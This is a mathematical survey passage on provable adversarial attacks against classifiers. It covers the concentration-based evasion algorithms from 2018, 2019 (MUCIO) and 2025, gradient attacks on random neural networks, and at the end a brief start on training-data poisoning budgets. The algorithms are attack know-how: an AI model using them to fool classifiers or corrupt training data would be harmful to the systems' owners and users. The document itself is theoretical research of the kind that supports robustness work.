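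For example, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and an attacker wants it to be wrong on 99%, the budget is about 460·√n. As n grows, this becomes a smaller fraction of the coordinates, as in the existence theorems.

The evasion theorem applies to uniformly random bits, the solid cube and the Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates. In each case, the size of a perturbation is the number of coordinates changed, so the attack may replace a chosen coordinate with any value the distribution allows. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody left open whether an efficient attack exists for Gaussian inputs under Euclidean distance, where the existence theorems also apply.

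They point out that the method extends to prediction-change attacks. The general theorem on sets S also gave them polynomial-time attacks on training data.

### Where the guarantee fails

The budget grows rapidly as the error rate falls because of the factor 1/ε. The table compares the budget with the radius from the McDiarmid argument for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because the attack's budget is an average, while the radius is a limit that holds for 99% of inputs.

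| Error rate ε | Average budget of the attack | Radius within which an error exists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 921 | 211 |
| 10% | 4,604 | 259 |
| 1% | 46,036 | 303 |
| 0.1% | 460,362 | 338 |

For an input with 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the guaranteed budget is about 46,000 changes. The guarantee is useless here, since an attacker who can change every coordinate can replace the whole input with any known error. Computing the partial expectations exactly would only lower the bound to about 30,000. At this error rate, the budget is smaller than n only when n exceeds about 212,000. With a million coordinates, the budget is still 46% of n, compared with 0.3% for the existence bound.

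These figures are only what the theorem guarantees, and the attack can do much better on particular sets. Suppose S is the 1% of 10,000-bit strings with the fewest ones. With exact partial expectations, the attack sets about the first 550 bits to 0, which changes half of them, and rarely changes a bit after that. It makes roughly 300 changes in total, not far above the 233 that suffice for 99% of strings.

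On other sets, the low threshold does waste changes. Let the first 9,000 bits each have weight 0.05 and the last 1,000 each have weight 1, and let S contain the 1% of strings with the smallest total weight. At first, setting a light bit to 0 raises the partial expectation by about 0.00004, which is above the threshold of 0.00002. The attack therefore sets about 3,000 light bits to 0 before it leaves any alone, and changes about 1,600 bits altogether. An attacker who changed only heavy bits could bring 99% of strings into S with about 75 changes.

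This happens because the threshold is fixed. It has to be below about ε/√n because the partial expectation starts at ε, where a small drop could bring it to zero. Once the partial expectation has risen to 1/2, such a drop is much less dangerous, but the attack still makes changes for gains of order ε/√n. The partial expectation may have to rise from ε almost to 1, so the attack can need up to about √n/ε such changes.

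The budget is sublinear, meaning a vanishing fraction of n, only if ε is well above 1/√n. The evasion theorem gives the precise conditions for a failure probability δ of 1 over a polynomial in n. The budget is sublinear if ε shrinks more slowly than (log n)/√n, and it is √n up to logarithmic factors if ε is at least 1 over a power of log n. (A paragraph earlier in the preprint prints the first condition the wrong way round.)

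The existence theorems cover every error rate that is not exponentially small in n. Even after the 2018 attack, a defender could hope that computational hardness would protect a classifier with an error rate such as 1/n. An attacker could find some error by drawing about n random inputs, but no known efficient method could find an error near a given input.

The preprint's abstract claims "strong barriers" to computational robustness, while the abstract of the conference version, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019), claims "some barriers" and limits the claim about evasion to specific spaces. The attack in both versions applies to constant error rates. In 2019, Etesami and colleagues extended it to every non-negligible error rate by measuring each gain relative to the current partial expectation.

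## 2019: a polynomial-time attack with the best possible budget

In July 2019, Etesami and colleagues posted an attack that also works on classifiers with low error rates, which the 2018 attack could not reach. They presented it in 2020 at SODA, a conference on algorithms. They call it MUCIO, short for "MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer". For every product distribution and every set S of probability at least ε, MUCIO moves a random input into S with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

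O(√(n·ln(1/(εδ))))

of its n coordinates. Its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't improve on this budget by more than a constant factor, because the uniform cube contains sets that lie that far from a δ fraction of its points.

The budget depends on ε only through a logarithm. If a classifier errs on one input in n, an attacker needs √(n·ln n) changes, up to a constant factor. The 2018 theorem did not cover error rates this small, which matter because standard learning algorithms can reduce the error rate to 1 over a polynomial in the number of training examples.

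Like its predecessor, MUCIO needs only a membership oracle and a sampler, goes through the coordinates from first to last without looking ahead, and assumes nothing about the shape of S. It differs in how it decides whether to change a coordinate.

Other researchers had already turned concentration proofs into algorithms, but for another purpose. In *Constructive proofs of concentration bounds*, Impagliazzo and Kabanets (2010) gave an algorithm that finds a statistically dependent group of random variables when the variables fail to concentrate. It doesn't look for a point of S near a given input.

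### Ratios in place of differences

The 2018 attack measures a coordinate by how much it changes the partial expectation. A rise from 0.010 to 0.011 counts the same as a rise from 0.500 to 0.501, although the first improves the attacker's chances by a tenth and the second by a five-hundredth. The attack's fixed threshold also has to be far below ε, so it uses much of its budget on tiny gains.

MUCIO compares partial expectations by their ratio. Let p be the partial expectation after the attack has chosen v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁, and let w be the value of coordinate i that raises it most, to p*. With a threshold λ > 0, the rule is:

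1. If p* ≥ e^λ·p, set vᵢ = w.
2. Otherwise, if the original value xᵢ would lower the partial expectation to e^(−λ)·p or less, set vᵢ = w.
3. Otherwise, keep the original value, vᵢ = xᵢ.

If the attacker knows the partial expectations exactly, this rule always ends in S. As in the 2018 attack, a replacement never lowers the partial expectation. Keeping a coordinate multiplies it by more than e^(−λ). The partial expectation therefore stays above zero, and after the last coordinate it must be 0 or 1, so it is 1. It remains to bound the number of changes.

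For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, a good choice of λ is about 0.03. The attack then changes a coordinate when a new value could raise the current chance of reaching S by about 3%, or when the original value would cut that chance by about 3%.

The effect appears on both sets that the previous section used to test the 2018 attack. In one, 9,000 light bits come before 1,000 heavy bits, and S contains the 1% of strings with the smallest total weight. Setting a light bit to 0 raises the chance of reaching S by only about 0.4%, so MUCIO leaves the light bits unchanged. Setting a heavy bit to 0 raises it by about 9% at first. With exact partial expectations, MUCIO changes roughly 50 bits on average, while the 2018 attack changes about 1,600.

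The other set is the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. There the first bit is worth about 2.7%, just below the 3% MUCIO requires to make a change. MUCIO changes nothing until bad luck, or the shrinking number of remaining bits, raises the worth of a single bit to 3%. It makes roughly 130 changes on average, compared with about 300 for the 2018 attack. An attacker who knew the rule behind S would need about 116.

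### The average number of changes

The proof tracks ln p, the logarithm of the partial expectation, which starts at ln ε and ends at ln 1 = 0, a total rise of ln(1/ε). Each replacement under step 1 contributes at least λ to this rise.

The coordinates that the attack keeps have a slight opposite effect, because a random value leaves p unchanged on average but lowers the average of ln p. For example, if a coordinate multiplies p by 1.03 or 0.97 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but the average of its logarithm is about −0.00045. This loss is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The proof needs a bound on the gap between the two.

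Let R be the factor by which a random value of coordinate i multiplies p. Its average is 1. When step 1 doesn't apply, R is never above e^λ. Let T be the larger of R and e^(−λ). Then ln T lies in an interval of length 2λ, and Hoeffding's lemma gives

E[T] ≤ exp(E[ln T] + λ²/2).

Since E[T] is at least 1, E[ln T] is at least −λ²/2. In the example with factors of 1.03 and 0.97, λ is about 0.03 and λ²/2 is 0.00045, so the bound is nearly exact.

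If the attack keeps the coordinate, ln p changes by ln T. If step 2 replaces it, then ln T = −λ but ln p doesn't fall, so the change in ln p exceeds ln T by at least λ. At every position, whichever step applies, the average change in ln p is therefore at least λ times the probability of a replacement, minus λ²/2. Like the 2018 proof, this argument relies on the coordinates being independent.

Adding up the n positions gives the central inequality:

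λ·E[changes] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

Equivalently, the average number of changes is at most ln(1/ε)/λ + nλ/2. The first term is the number of steps of size λ needed for the climb, and the second pays for the losses on kept coordinates. A small λ makes the climb slow, while a large λ lets the losses grow. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at λ = √(2·ln(1/ε)/n), and it then comes to

√(2n·ln(1/ε)).

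With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, each term is about 152 and the total is about 303. A logarithm replaces the 2018 budget's factor of 1/ε because the distance from ε to 1 on a logarithmic scale is only ln(1/ε).

### A budget that holds for almost every input

An average of 303 changes would still allow thousands on a few inputs. Etesami and colleagues use induction over the coordinates to bound the number of changes for all but a fraction δ of inputs. The same argument can be stated using one quantity, Q = e^(λK)/p, where K is the number of replacements so far.

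Under step 1, the numerator of Q grows by a factor of e^λ and the denominator by at least as much, so Q doesn't increase. When step 1 doesn't apply, Q grows by a factor of at most 1/T. For a kept coordinate this is immediate, since p is multiplied by T. For a replacement under step 2, the numerator grows by e^λ, which equals 1/T, and p doesn't fall. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to −ln T gives

E[1/T] ≤ exp(−E[ln T] + λ²/2) ≤ e^(λ²).

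So the average of Q grows by a factor of at most e^(λ²) per coordinate. It starts at 1/ε. At the end p is 1 and Q equals e^(λK), where K is now the total number of replacements. The average of e^(λK) is therefore at most e^(nλ²)/ε, and Markov's inequality gives, for every k,

P(K ≥ k) ≤ exp(nλ² − kλ)/ε.

The best threshold is λ = k/(2n), which makes the right-hand side exp(−k²/(4n))/ε. Setting this equal to δ yields the budget

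k = 2·√(n·ln(1/(εδ))).

With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, k is about 607. (The parameters printed at the end of the published proof multiply the logarithms of 1/ε and 1/δ instead of adding them. That choice doesn't give the budget in the theorem, but the inequality above does.)

### Comparison with an unlimited attacker

The existence argument from McDiarmid's inequality also has an average form and a form that covers all but a δ fraction of inputs. The table compares the guarantees for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. The MUCIO figures assume exact partial expectations.

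| Error rate ε | 2018 attack, average | MUCIO, average | Existence bound, average | MUCIO, 99% of inputs | Existence bound, 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 921 | 118 | 59 | 460 | 211 |
| 1% | 46,036 | 303 | 152 | 607 | 303 |
| 0.01% | 4.6 million | 429 | 215 | 743 | 366 |
| 0.0001% | 460 million | 526 | 263 | 858 | 415 |

MUCIO's budget of 303 at an error rate of 1% is an average, so it is a coincidence that it equals the existence radius for 99% of inputs. MUCIO's average budget is always exactly twice the average budget in the existence bound. For budgets that cover 99% of inputs, the ratio is 2 when ε = δ and stays below 2√2, or about 2.83, for other values.

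The existence bound is only an upper limit on the distance. For uniformly random bits with ε = δ = 0.01, the exact distance is 233, so MUCIO's 607 is 2.6 times the optimum. As ε and δ become very small, the existence bound approaches the exact distance on the cube, and MUCIO stays within a factor of about 2.83 of the best possible attack. "Optimal" in the paper's title means optimal up to a constant factor of this size.

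If S is a classifier's error region, the table describes an evasion attack. For a classifier with an error rate of one in a million on inputs with 10,000 independent coordinates, the 2018 guarantee is useless because it allows 460 million changes, more than the number of coordinates. MUCIO can make the classifier fail on 99% of inputs by changing at most 858 coordinates, or 8.6% of them. With a million coordinates, it changes at most 0.86% of them.

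The attack can also adjust a random input until a function f is close to its average, where f depends on n independent coordinates and changes by at most 1 when a single coordinate changes. By the bounded-differences inequality that Zhao states, f exceeds its average by 1/2 or more with probability at most exp(−1/(2n)). The set where f is below that level could therefore have a probability of only about 1/(2n), or one in 20,000 when n = 10,000. The 2018 attack gives no useful guarantee for such a rare set, but MUCIO reaches it from 99% of inputs with at most about 762 changes. If f was above its average at the start, undoing these changes one at a time must at some point give a value within 1 of the average. Etesami and colleagues call this an algorithmic variant of McDiarmid's inequality.

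### Partial expectations too small to estimate

So far the attacker has known every partial expectation exactly. A real attacker has to estimate them by sampling, which is harder with the ratio rule because it needs a small relative error, while the 2018 attack needed only a small absolute error. If p is 1/2, ten thousand random draws give an estimate with a relative error of about 1%. If p is one in a million, ten thousand draws will probably contain no member of S, so the estimate will be zero.

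The rule keeps p above zero, but in principle p could shrink by a factor of nearly e^(−λ) at every coordinate. In the running example, p could fall to about 0.01·e^(−303), which is too small to estimate with polynomially many draws.

Etesami and colleagues therefore add a stopping rule. If the partial expectation falls to ε·e^(−θ) or below, for a chosen θ, the attack aborts and leaves all remaining coordinates unchanged. (The printed rule tests the original value xᵢ before the attack can replace it, but the proof requires the test to apply to the values the attack has chosen.) The attack then never needs to estimate a partial expectation below this threshold. The proof must still show that the attack rarely aborts.

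Only kept coordinates can lower ln p. Let yᵢ be the change in ln p at coordinate i if the attack keeps it, and 0 otherwise. Every yᵢ lies between −λ and λ. Its average, given everything that has happened before, is at least −λ²/2, by the same Jensen-gap argument. If the averages were at least zero, the running sums of the yᵢ would form a submartingale, which is a random sequence that doesn't tend downwards. Here they can drift down slightly, by at most nλ²/2 in total. A version of Azuma's inequality allows for such a drift and bounds the chance that the sum has fallen to −θ at any given position by

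exp(−(θ − nλ²/2)²/(2nλ²)).

The attack has n opportunities to abort, so its total chance of aborting is at most n times this number. Choosing

θ = nλ²/2 + λ·√(2n·ln(2n/δ))

brings the total down to δ/2. In the example, θ is about 21 and the floor is about 8 × 10⁻¹². That is very small, but at the threshold for the average budget the floor never drops below ε³δ/(2n), so a polynomial number of draws is enough to estimate any partial expectation above it.

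If half of δ is set aside for aborted runs and bad estimates, the attacker's budget for 99% of inputs rises only slightly, from 607 to about 630.

### What the attack costs to run

The proof requires each estimate to have a relative error of at most γ = δ/(24n²), because small errors can add up over n coordinates and all the estimates must be accurate at the same time. In the example, γ is about 4 × 10⁻¹². Even when p is 1/2, a relative error that small takes about 1/γ² draws, or more than 10²² samples per coordinate.

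The published sample size is larger still, at 8/(γ³·ε·e^(−θ)) or about 10⁴⁶ draws for a single estimate, because it allows for partial expectations all the way down to the floor. The 2018 attack, with its own published sample sizes, needed about 10³⁰ queries for a whole input. MUCIO therefore has a smaller budget than the 2018 attack, but its proven bound on computation is larger. These figures come from constants that nobody tried to optimise, so they are a poor guide to how many samples the attack would need in practice.

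To recognise a 3% improvement, an attacker needs a relative error of perhaps 1%, which takes about a million draws when p is 0.01. With two possible values for each of 10,000 bits, attacking one input would take roughly 20 billion queries, and fewer as p rises. The theorem doesn't cover an attack with such coarse estimates.

The number of draws the attack needs grows at most polynomially with n. With the published constants, it is at most of order n¹³/(ε⁶δ⁷), so doubling n multiplies this bound by about 8,000. If the number of draws were exponential in n, doubling n would square it. The theorem therefore rules out the kind of protection that cryptography offers, where a modestly longer key makes an attack permanently infeasible. But a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that the attack is practical at a particular n, and the exponents here are high enough that the published version is infeasible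 at every size of interest.

A defender's one remaining option is an error rate too small for random draws to hit, such as 2^(−100). The attack would then need a budget of only about 1,720 changes for 99% of inputs when n = 10,000, but it could not run in any realistic time.

### Why an efficient attack must query distant points

When MUCIO has fixed only a few coordinates, it resamples all the others, so on the cube it tests strings that differ from x in thousands of bits, even though the string it returns differs from x in only a few hundred. Etesami and colleagues prove that no efficient attack that works for every S can confine its queries to the neighbourhood of x that it is searching.

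They start with an attacker who receives x, writes down a list of m points within distance d of x, and then tests them all, hoping that one lies in S. Such an attack is non-adaptive, because no answer influences a later query. The inputs are uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s. To defeat the attacker, pick random signs a₁, …, aₙ, keep them secret, and let S be the half-space of all strings z with

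a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ ≤ 0.

This set has probability at least 1/2. For a given x, the products aᵢxᵢ are independent random signs, so their sum typically has a size of order √n and is positive about half the time. Suppose the sum is at least c√n for a small constant c, which happens with probability close to 1/2. Flipping coordinate i lowers the sum by 2aᵢxᵢ. A point y on the list therefore lies in S only if the products at the changed positions add up to at least c√n/2.

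But the attacker chose these positions without knowing the signs. The products there are just d or fewer random signs, whose sum has a typical size of at most √d. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that they add up to c√n/2 is at most

exp(−c²n/(8d)).

A list of m points succeeds with at most m times this probability, so m must be of order exp(c²n/(8d)) for the attack to have a constant chance. Since this holds on average over the random signs, some fixed half-space defeats the attack as well. Etesami and colleagues prove the theorem for any constants ε and δ with ε + δ < 1. If the sum is above 1, the attacker can return x unchanged and succeed often enough.

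The paper's abstract describes these lower bounds as exponential. For a distance d of order √n, the argument gives a list of length exp(c′√n) for some constant c′, which grows faster than any polynomial but is much smaller than 2ⁿ. The formal theorem rules out only lists of polynomial length, as long as d is at most n^(1−β) for a constant β > 0.

In moderate dimensions, flipping random bits can be enough to reach the set from a typical string. For a half-space S of this type with probability 1% and n = 10,000, an attacker who flips 607 random bits, which is MUCIO's budget, lands in S about once in two million attempts. An attacker who cares only about typical inputs could keep trying until one attempt succeeds, with far fewer queries than MUCIO would need. But if the starting string is farther from S than 99% of strings, the chance per attempt falls below one in 10¹⁹. With a million bits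 and a budget of 6,070 flips, the chance is below one in 10⁵⁰ even from a typical string.

The theorem fails without the restriction to nearby points, because a non-adaptive attacker who may query distant points can easily succeed against these half-spaces. If a half-space has probability 1/2 in 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate i of a random member has the sign opposite to aᵢ about 50.4% of the time. A few hundred thousand random queries are enough to detect this bias and recover nearly all the signs. The attacker then knows which coordinates of x to flip and can return a nearby point of S without testing it.

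The last step extends the lower bound to adaptive attacks that stay close to x. Suppose an attack searches for a point of S within distance r and queries only points within that distance. The search ends at the first yes from the oracle. Every earlier answer is no, so the attacker could have assumed these answers and listed all the queries in advance. The attack is therefore no better than a non-adaptive one, and for r up to n^(1−β) it needs more than polynomially many queries. Any efficient attack that works for every S has to test points farther away than the one it returns, as MUCIO does.

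This applies to attackers who learn only whether a point is in S. Many practical attacks on neural networks stay close to the original image, but they use the network's gradients or confidence scores, which show the direction of an error before the attack reaches it.

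## Attacks under other distances and distributions

The budget of MUCIO, the 2019 attack, is the number of coordinates it can change, by any amount. Etesami and colleagues extended the attack to cases where some coordinates use more of the budget than others, and to Gaussian inputs under distances that measure the size of a change. For Euclidean distance, their attack needed a far larger budget than the existence theorems require. The first Euclidean attack whose budget does not grow with the dimension appeared in 2025.

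### Coordinates with different costs

Suppose that changing coordinate i adds a weight cᵢ to the distance, and scale the weights so that their squares add up to n. Etesami and colleagues adapt MUCIO by replacing its threshold λ with λcᵢ, so the gain required in the logarithm of the partial expectation is proportional to the coordinate's weight. The proof is nearly the same. Each replacement now gains at least λcᵢ, and a kept coordinate loses at most λ²cᵢ²/2 on average. These losses still add up to at most nλ²/2, so the old budgets hold for the total weight of the changed coordinates.

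For example, let 1,000 of 10,000 coordinates have weight 3 and the other 9,000 have weight 1/3. With ε = 0.01, the attack changes a coordinate of weight 3 if that improves its chance of reaching the target set S by at least about 10%, and one of weight 1/3 if the improvement is at least about 1%. The total weight of the changed coordinates is at most 303 on average, equivalent to about 100 coordinates of weight 3 or 900 of weight 1/3.

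Talagrand proved a stronger existence result, in which the costs may depend on the whole input x. For example, an attacker who wants to hide changes in a photograph might want the cost of changing a pixel to depend on all the pixels around it, because a change is harder to notice in grass than in a clear sky. MUCIO's proof works only if cᵢ depends on no coordinates other than those before i, because Hoeffding's lemma needs a bound on the step that is fixed before xᵢ is drawn. Etesami and colleagues therefore do not obtain an algorithmic version of Talagrand's inequality, and they don't know whether one is possible.

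Fixed weights are enough to extend the algorithmic version of McDiarmid's inequality to functions f that change by at most cᵢ, instead of 1, when coordinate i changes. The cᵢ can now have any scale. Let C = √(Σcᵢ²). For 99% of inputs, f is at most 1.52C above its average. An attacker may want to bring f closer to the average, for example to at most 0.1C above it. By McDiarmid's inequality, at least 1 − exp(−2 × 0.1²), or about 2%, of inputs already satisfy this. The weighted attack can reach this set from 99% of inputs by changing coordinates with a total weight of at most 5.8C, and f changes by at most the same amount. An attacker who doesn't know the average can estimate it well enough from random inputs.

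If f is a plain sum, the attacker can do this without MUCIO by lowering a few large terms. The theorem is useful when the coordinates interact and the attacker can only evaluate f.

### Carrying an attack from one space to another

Mathematicians often prove concentration in one space by mapping it to another. Etesami and colleagues define a version of this technique for attacks. Suppose an attack exists in a second space and we want one in the first. A reduction consists of two efficient maps, F from the first space to the second and G back again, with three properties:

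- *They carry the distributions over.* F turns a random point of the first space into a nearly random point of the second, and G does the reverse. "Nearly" means that no event's probability is off by more than a small η.
- *G is almost Lipschitz.* The distance between G(z) and G(z′) is at most L times the distance between z and z′, plus a slack b.
- *They almost undo each other.* G(F(x)) is always within b of x.

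Both maps may use randomness. To move x into S, the attacker computes z = F(x) and runs the known attack on z, targeting the set S′ of points that G sends into S with probability at least ε/2. If the attack returns z′, the attacker samples G(z′) repeatedly until a sample lies in S. When the known attack has budget k, the final point is within Lk + 2b of x.

S′ is large enough for this to work. If η is negligible, G sends a random point into S with probability ε. Points outside S′ contribute less than ε/2 to that figure, so S′ must have probability at least ε/2. (The published construction uses a threshold of 1/2. That can leave S′ empty, for instance if G scatters every point so widely that it lands in S only 1% of the time.)

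### Gaussian inputs under ℓ1 distance

Etesami and colleagues use a reduction to attack inputs whose n coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, with the ℓ1 distance as the cost. The second space is a cube of random bits. A string of N fair bits contains N/2 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √N/2, and the count is nearly normal. A string can therefore stand for a Gaussian coordinate:

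1. F rounds N/2 + xᵢ√N/2 to a whole number and picks a random N-bit string with that many ones. It does this for every coordinate and joins the n strings.
2. G counts the ones in each string and draws a Gaussian value from the interval that F would round to that count.

Each flipped bit moves a coordinate by about 2/√N, so the attacker can now make small adjustments. On a cube with nN bits, MUCIO needs a budget of order √(nN·ln(1/(εδ))). Multiplying by 2/√N cancels N, and the attack has an ℓ1 budget of

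O(√(n·ln(1/(εδ)))).

With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the constants give a distance bound of about 1,260, apart from rounding. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an exact worst-case distance of 465, and two random inputs are about 11,300 apart. Running MUCIO directly on the Gaussian coordinates would give a bound worse by a factor of order √(ln n), because MUCIO could replace ordinary values with extreme ones.

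Etesami and colleagues set N = n and treat the mismatch between the bit counts and the Gaussian distribution as negligible. But the mismatch over all n coordinates is of order 1/√n, which is too large for a target set of probability 1/n. A larger N, still polynomial, makes both the mismatch and the rounding error as small as needed without changing the budget.

### The gap under Euclidean distance

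The Gaussian distribution is far more concentrated under Euclidean distance. For ε = δ = 0.01, 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of S in any dimension. In general, the distance is of order √(ln(1/(εδ))).

The ℓ1 attack doesn't achieve this, because its proof allows it to put most of the change into a few coordinates. If the change were spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, an ℓ1 distance of 1,260 would be a Euclidean distance of only 12.6. Etesami and colleagues instead used MUCIO's bound on the number of changed coordinates. In almost every Gaussian vector, all coordinates are smaller in size than a small multiple of √(ln n), so changing about √n of them moves the vector by at most n^(1/4) times logarithmic factors.

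This guarantee is weak in practice. For n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, it allows about 650 changes of up to 10 each. Together they can move an input a Euclidean distance of up to 255, which is more than the distance of about 141 between two random inputs.

The same attack works on the unit sphere, whose coordinates are not independent. The attacker stretches x to the length of a random Gaussian vector, attacks the stretched vector, and scales the result back to the sphere. Scaling back divides distances by about √n, so the attack's perturbation shrinks from order n^(1/4) to order n^(−1/4), again with logarithmic factors, while adversarial examples already exist within a distance of order n^(−1/2).

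In *New Algorithmic Directions in Optimal Transport and Applications for Product Spaces* (2025), Beigi, Etesami and colleagues closed the gap in n, answering a question that Etesami and colleagues had left open in 2019.

### An attack that shifts every coordinate slightly

Optimal transport is the problem of turning random points from one distribution into random points from another while moving them as little as possible on average. Beigi and colleagues turn a random Gaussian vector x into a random Gaussian vector y that lies in S. Like MUCIO, their algorithm goes through the coordinates in order, but it has no threshold. Once it has chosen y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, it proceeds as follows:

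1. It draws M − 1 fresh normal numbers and hides xᵢ among them at a random position.
2. It draws M values from the distribution that coordinate i has among members of S starting with y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁. To get each one, it completes the vector at random until the membership oracle returns yes, and then reads off coordinate i.
3. It sorts both lists and pairs them by rank. The partner of xᵢ becomes yᵢ.

Because xᵢ is equally likely to be any member of its list, its partner is a random member of the other list. Each yᵢ therefore has exactly the right distribution, and y always ends up in S.

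The bound on the distance comes from a 1996 inequality of Talagrand's, separate from his result about costs. It states that the average squared distance between a Gaussian vector and its transported version is at most twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the target distribution differs from the original. Restricting a distribution to a set of probability ε gives a divergence of ln(1/ε) in any dimension. Beigi and colleagues show that the inequality still holds when the algorithm must choose each coordinate without seeing later ones. The average squared distance is therefore at most 2·ln(1/ε), plus an error that shrinks as M grows.

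For ε = 0.01, this gives an average distance of at most about 3.03 in every dimension. The existence bound is 2.33.

If S contains the 1% of vectors with the smallest sums, and each vector has 10,000 coordinates, the algorithm shifts each coordinate by only about 0.03. MUCIO can't do this because it either replaces a coordinate or leaves it unchanged.

The algorithm also avoids the problem that tiny partial expectations cause for MUCIO. If a prefix u has probability P(u) and can be completed to a member of S with probability s(u), step 2 takes 1/s(u) attempts per value on average. The algorithm reaches u with probability P(u)·s(u)/ε, since its choices follow the distribution of members of S. Multiplying this probability by the number of attempts gives P(u)/ε, and summing over all prefixes of a given length gives an average of at most 1/ε attempts per value. The algorithm rarely reaches prefixes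 that need many attempts, so it needs no rule for aborting.

It makes at most Mn/ε queries on average. The proven error bound is small only if M is at least of order n², so for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 the total is around 10¹⁴ queries, ignoring constants. That is still a lot for one input, though far fewer than MUCIO's published sample sizes require.

The bound is weaker in its dependence on δ. To cover all but a δ fraction of inputs, Beigi and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which gives a budget of about √(2·ln(1/ε))/δ. With ε = δ = 0.01, this is 303, more than the distance between two random inputs. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance instead gives √(2·ln(1/ε)/δ), or about 30. The existence bound of 4.65 is much lower because it grows only with √(ln(1/δ)). Their result therefore matches the best possible order when δ is constant, but not when the attack must almost never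 fail.

The stretching argument extends the new attack to the unit sphere, where the average distance is about 3.03/√n for ε = 0.01. The table shows how each budget grows with n when ε and δ are constant.

| Inputs and distance | Efficient attack, 2019 | Efficient attack, 2025 | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ1 | √n | √n | √n |
| Gaussian, Euclidean | n^(1/4), with logarithmic factors | constant | constant |
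| Unit sphere, Euclidean | n^(−1/4), with logarithmic factors | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |

### What the budgets allow on an image

Beigi and colleagues also use reductions to handle the solid cube, where every pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1. The normal distribution function turns a Gaussian coordinate into a uniform one and shrinks distances by a factor of at least 2.5. For ε = 0.01, the average Euclidean distance is therefore at most about 1.2, however many pixels there are.

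With 10,000 pixels, a Euclidean budget of 1.2 would let an attacker shift every pixel by about three brightness levels out of 255, which nobody would notice, or turn one black pixel white. MUCIO's Hamming budget of 607 would let the attacker turn 607 black pixels white, a very visible change with a Euclidean distance of nearly 25. These figures don't apply to photographs, because the solid cube consists of images of random noise.

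No attack can guarantee a small ℓ∞ distance for every S on these distributions. For example, if S consists of the images whose first pixel is among the darkest 1%, the attacker has to darken that pixel by about half its range on average, no matter how many other pixels the image has.

### Using the network's gradient

The attacks so far treat the classifier as a black box and work for every target set. An attacker who knows a neural network's weights can also compute its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Several papers prove that the gradient is enough to fool networks with random weights, such as those that have not yet been trained. The network labels an input by the sign of its output f(x), and the attack succeeds if the sign changes.

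The simplest case is a linear classifier, which takes the sign of w·x for a random vector w. In n dimensions, w·x is typically about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√n. Moving x a distance t against w lowers this by t‖w‖, so the shortest step that changes the sign has length about ‖x‖/√n. When n = 10,000, that is 1% of the length of x. The gradient of w·x is w, so the attacker can compute this step directly.

In a deeper network, the gradient can change as the input moves. Daniely and Schacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that following the gradient still changes the output's sign within a distance of ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers networks of constant depth with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

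*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) showed that one gradient step is enough for two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs, provided the number of hidden units is less than exponential in n. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* reports that Bartlett and co-workers then extended the single-step attack to deeper networks, requiring only that no layer be exponentially wider than another, and that Montanari and Wu removed the width condition.

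Montanari and Wu's *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) also covers units other than ReLU. For two-layer networks, it proves that the length of the step, relative to the input, tends to zero as the network grows. The scale of the input matters for such units because, if an activation function is zero over some range and all the hidden units receive values in that range, a small change to the input does not change the output.

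These theorems fix the input and draw the network at random, the reverse of the concentration results. Since they hold for every fixed input, a random network is vulnerable on most inputs from any distribution, even one without independent coordinates. The attacker also needs neither true labels nor a sampler. However, an untrained network assigns labels arbitrarily, so the theorems show only that its predictions are easy to change, not that the weakness remains after training.

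### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth and any width have adversarial examples, but gives no algorithm for finding them.

The argument is easiest for odd activation functions, where f(−x) = −f(x). Random first-layer weights have the same distribution after any rotation, so testing a random network on a fixed input is equivalent to testing it on a randomly rotated input. The output is zero or above for at least half of the rotated inputs, and zero or below for at least half. Rotations are concentrated, so almost every rotated input is close to one whose output has the opposite sign, unless the output is exactly zero.

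The rotations act on the numbers stored at each position, called channels, so the bound depends on how many channels the input has. With q channels, the theorem guarantees a change of sign for 99% of random networks within a distance of 13/√(q − 2) times the input's length. A network without convolutions counts as having a single position, so each input is a channel. With 10,000 inputs, the bound is 13% of the input's length. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the bound exceeds the input's length and is too large to give a useful guarantee.

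*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) supplies the missing algorithm, a single gradient step, and proves that it fools random convolutional networks. The step is about as short as in Daniely and Schacham's theorem, which is essentially the shortest possible length. The result requires that the width not grow too much from one layer to the next, a condition that the existence proof does not need.

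## Attacks on training data and on coin-tossing protocols

The attacks on arbitrary target sets require independent coordinates. Training sets fit this requirement better than photographs, whose pixels are far from independent. Learning theorists usually assume that the m examples in a training set are independent draws from one distribution. If each coordinate is a whole labelled example, the training set then follows a product distribution, even if the pixels within each example are dependent. Hamming distance is also a natural measure here, because it counts the examples an attacker has replaced.

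In a poisoning attack, the attacker replaces training examples so that the learner produces a bad classifier. If a bad outcome sometimes happens by chance, an attacker can make it almost certain by replacing about √m of the m training examples.

### From a training run to a target set

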